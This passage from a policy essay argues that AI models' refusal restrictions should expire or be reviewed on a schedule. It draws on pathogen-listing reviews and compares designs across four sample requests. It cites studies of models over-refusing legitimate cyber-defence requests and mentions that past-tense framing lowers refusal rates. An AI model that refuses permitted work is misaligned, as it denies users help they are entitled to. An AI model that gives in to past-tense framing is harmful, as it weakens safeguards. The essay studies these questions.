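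The government also moved the Nipah virus into its strictest group, because the virus spreads between people and kills many of those it infects. An expiry date can only end a restriction, while a review can also tighten it.

However, reviews often run late. APHIS published its first notice of this review in March 2020, so the changes took almost five years to come into force. An earlier review, filed under a 2014 docket number, had already proposed removing three of the five agents, according to Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*. If those three already no longer needed to be listed at that time, laboratories bore the burden about ten years longer than necessary.

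Reviewers may also be more inclined to add rules than to remove them. The AI company Conjecture wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) to protect research that might speed up the development of powerful AI. The policy calls for quarterly reviews, with an emphasis on clarifying the rules and adding ones that promote safety, but does not mention looking for rules that are no longer necessary.

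### The case for stating a half-life

The main benefit would be fewer needless refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that highly conservative safeguards often refuse safe requests. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests from student teams defending computer systems against professional attackers at an American competition. Models refused or evaded 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack.

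The models in the study date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The study also didn't record how old the flaws were. A half-life would prevent only those refusals whose reason had expired, and nobody seems to have measured how many there are.

A stated half-life would also make the developer's reasoning easier to challenge. If the developer publishes its estimates of H₀, B, T and the remainder, a locksmith or an insurer with better figures can point out an error. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to have guaranteed deadlines for decisions about pathogen data and a right to appeal to a neutral body. An AI developer could offer similar deadlines and appeals to users who think a restriction is out of date.

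Finally, a half-life would give the developer a reason to review a restriction at a set time. This would help only if renewal took some effort. US invention secrecy orders last one year, but officials renew nearly all of them. A developer could avoid routine renewals by requiring a new estimate of the remaining danger each time.

### The case against, and some replies

A policy that gives a half-life of "10 months" may look more precise than it is. In the example, getting the half-life wrong by a factor of two moves the end of the restriction by more than four years. But a fixed category also relies on an unstated assumption that the half-life is infinite.

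Small errors in the date also matter little, because H and B are nearly equal around that time. If the developer starts answering 10 months too early, the net loss is equal to about four months of benefit, and if it starts 10 months too late, the loss is about three months. Answering from the first day would cause a net loss of about 42 years of benefit, so a rough estimate can be good enough to avoid the worst mistakes. This reply works for software, where a rough estimate is possible, but not for pathogens, where experts may disagree about whether the danger is rising or falling.

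A developer that refuses for too long can start answering later, but one that answers too soon can't take the information back from the people who have it. Conjecture likewise tells its staff to assume that anything they share publicly about its research will stay public.

A developer can allow for this by waiting longer than the formula suggests. Waiting until H is a quarter of B adds two half-lives, which lengthens the wait from 53 months to 73. If the model is hosted, the developer can also limit the damage from a mistake by restoring the refusal. That isn't possible once a model's weights are public, so the developer of an open-weight model should require a much larger margin or leave the restriction in place.

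Users might get around an age rule by falsely claiming that a product is obsolete, because models refuse less when a request is set in the past, as Said and Sani found in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). An age rule should therefore depend on evidence about the product and give no weight to the user's description.

Honest users can't rely on their own statements either. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. Without the statement, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the sensitivity of the requests doesn't fully explain the difference. Checking a user's identity or an official record would be fairer to honest users and harder for attackers to fake.

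When 39 of every 40 vulnerable devices are gone, the total harm may have fallen below B. But if attackers still try each remaining device as often as before, its owner is in as much danger as on the first day. The last owners are often people who can't afford a replacement, while much of the benefit of answering goes to researchers, students and hobbyists.

One reply is to give more weight to harm to these owners. Giving it four times the weight adds two half-lives, or 20 months. Measurement can't settle how much weight they deserve, because that is a question of fairness. A free repair or replacement would help them more than any refusal, because it would protect them from attackers who already have the information. They also need clear advice about the weakness, which a model should give at any time.

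A danger that has faded can return. Car thefts surged after years of calm, and methamphetamine producers returned to a recipe that most had given up. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance each year of returning to its original level of 40B, where B is the yearly benefit of answering. If the developer takes six months to notice and restore the refusal, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40B, or B a year, which cancels the benefit. If the developer takes two weeks, about as long as Anthropic needed to train a new filter in June 2026, the expected harm is about 0.08B a year.

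Being able to reverse a decision quickly may therefore matter more than estimating the half-life accurately. A developer that doesn't watch for new attacks should be much slower to lift a restriction, or not lift it at all.

### Four requests

The five designs give different results for the same question. The table shows what a simple version of each would imply for the detailed, potentially dangerous part of an answer. In all four cases, the model could still give general facts and safety advice.

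| Request | Fixed categories | Expiry date | Expiry event | Live check | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restorer asks about a 1990s immobilizer | Refuse | Depends on which half-life sets the date | Answer once few such cars remain | Answer if official figures show that few remain | Decide system by system |
| A defender asks about an old flaw in an unsupported router | Answer if the owner permits it | Answer | Refuse, because no patch is coming | Refuse while attacks continue | Answer verified defenders |
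| A historian asks about a withdrawn chemical product | Refuse | Answer | Answer after the withdrawal | Depends on the country | Refuse if people can still make it |
| A student asks about a dangerous pathogen | Refuse | No date to set | Refuse, except perhaps in an outbreak | Refuse unless its status has changed | Refuse until experts remove it from the list |

The expiry date for the immobilizer restriction depends on what the developer measures. If the harm starts at 40B and declines as fast as thefts have recently fallen, the restriction ends after 53 months. If it declines only as fast as owners scrap their cars, with a half-life of 15 years, the restriction lasts about 80 years. A live check could also mislead, because reviewers who search for one rare car might miss the millions of newer cars with the same chip. They could search for the chip instead. In the meantime, the AI model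 can explain how immobilizers work in general and direct the restorer to a locksmith or a supplier of replacement parts.

The designs differ most in the router case. An unsupported router will probably never get a patch, so a rule that allows answers only after a patch will never allow one. A live check based only on danger would also lead to refusal, and would be strictest while attackers were using the flaw, when the defender most needs help. Both results come from measuring H but not B. The model should always explain how to detect an attack, isolate the router and replace it. It is harder to say whether the model should also help test a working exploit, but permission or verification is a better basis for that decision than the flaw's age.

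Researchers disagree about how a model should treat such a defender. Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at working out a user's intent, partly from the longer conversation. Linder and colleagues would have the model judge the technical content of the request, because an attacker can hide the real purpose. Both groups think a user's stated purpose is unreliable. For the router, judging by content has the advantage that the model can help isolate a device without knowing who is asking, because that help is useful to a defender and nearly useless to an attacker.

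A historian studying a withdrawn chemical product may want to know who made it, whom it harmed and why it left the market, none of which requires instructions for making it. For the instructions, both an expiry date and an expiry event give the wrong result. Withdrawing the product doesn't change its chemistry, and leftover stock or foreign suppliers may remain, so withdrawal shouldn't end the restriction. A live check might confirm a ban in one country while the user lives in another.

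Rescorla argues that defenses against chemical and biological misuse of AI will largely have to be physical, such as restricting precursors and detecting attempts to buy them. Refusing may still be worthwhile, especially when a user asks how to get around those controls.

For the pathogen, the right answer depends on both the organism and the details requested. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels and would leave the vast majority unrestricted. Their rules would cover only newly created data, and they concern the training of AI models more than a chatbot's answers. Even so, their approach suggests that a developer should restrict a narrow set of details instead of all of virology.

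They also want an expert board to revisit the rules regularly. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related paper in *Science*, likewise calls on governments to reassess and refine the restrictions. One reason is that forecasts in this field are poor. Jassi Pannu, who worked on the proposal with Bloomfield, told Axios for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends". This difficulty is a strong argument against setting an expiry date years in advance.

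If the danger from a pathogen is growing, the formula gives the latest date when a developer should start refusing. If answering a question now does an eighth as much harm as good, and the harm doubles every four years, the harm will equal the benefit after three doublings, or 12 years. A developer should start refusing well before then, because people can save today's answers and use them later with better tools.
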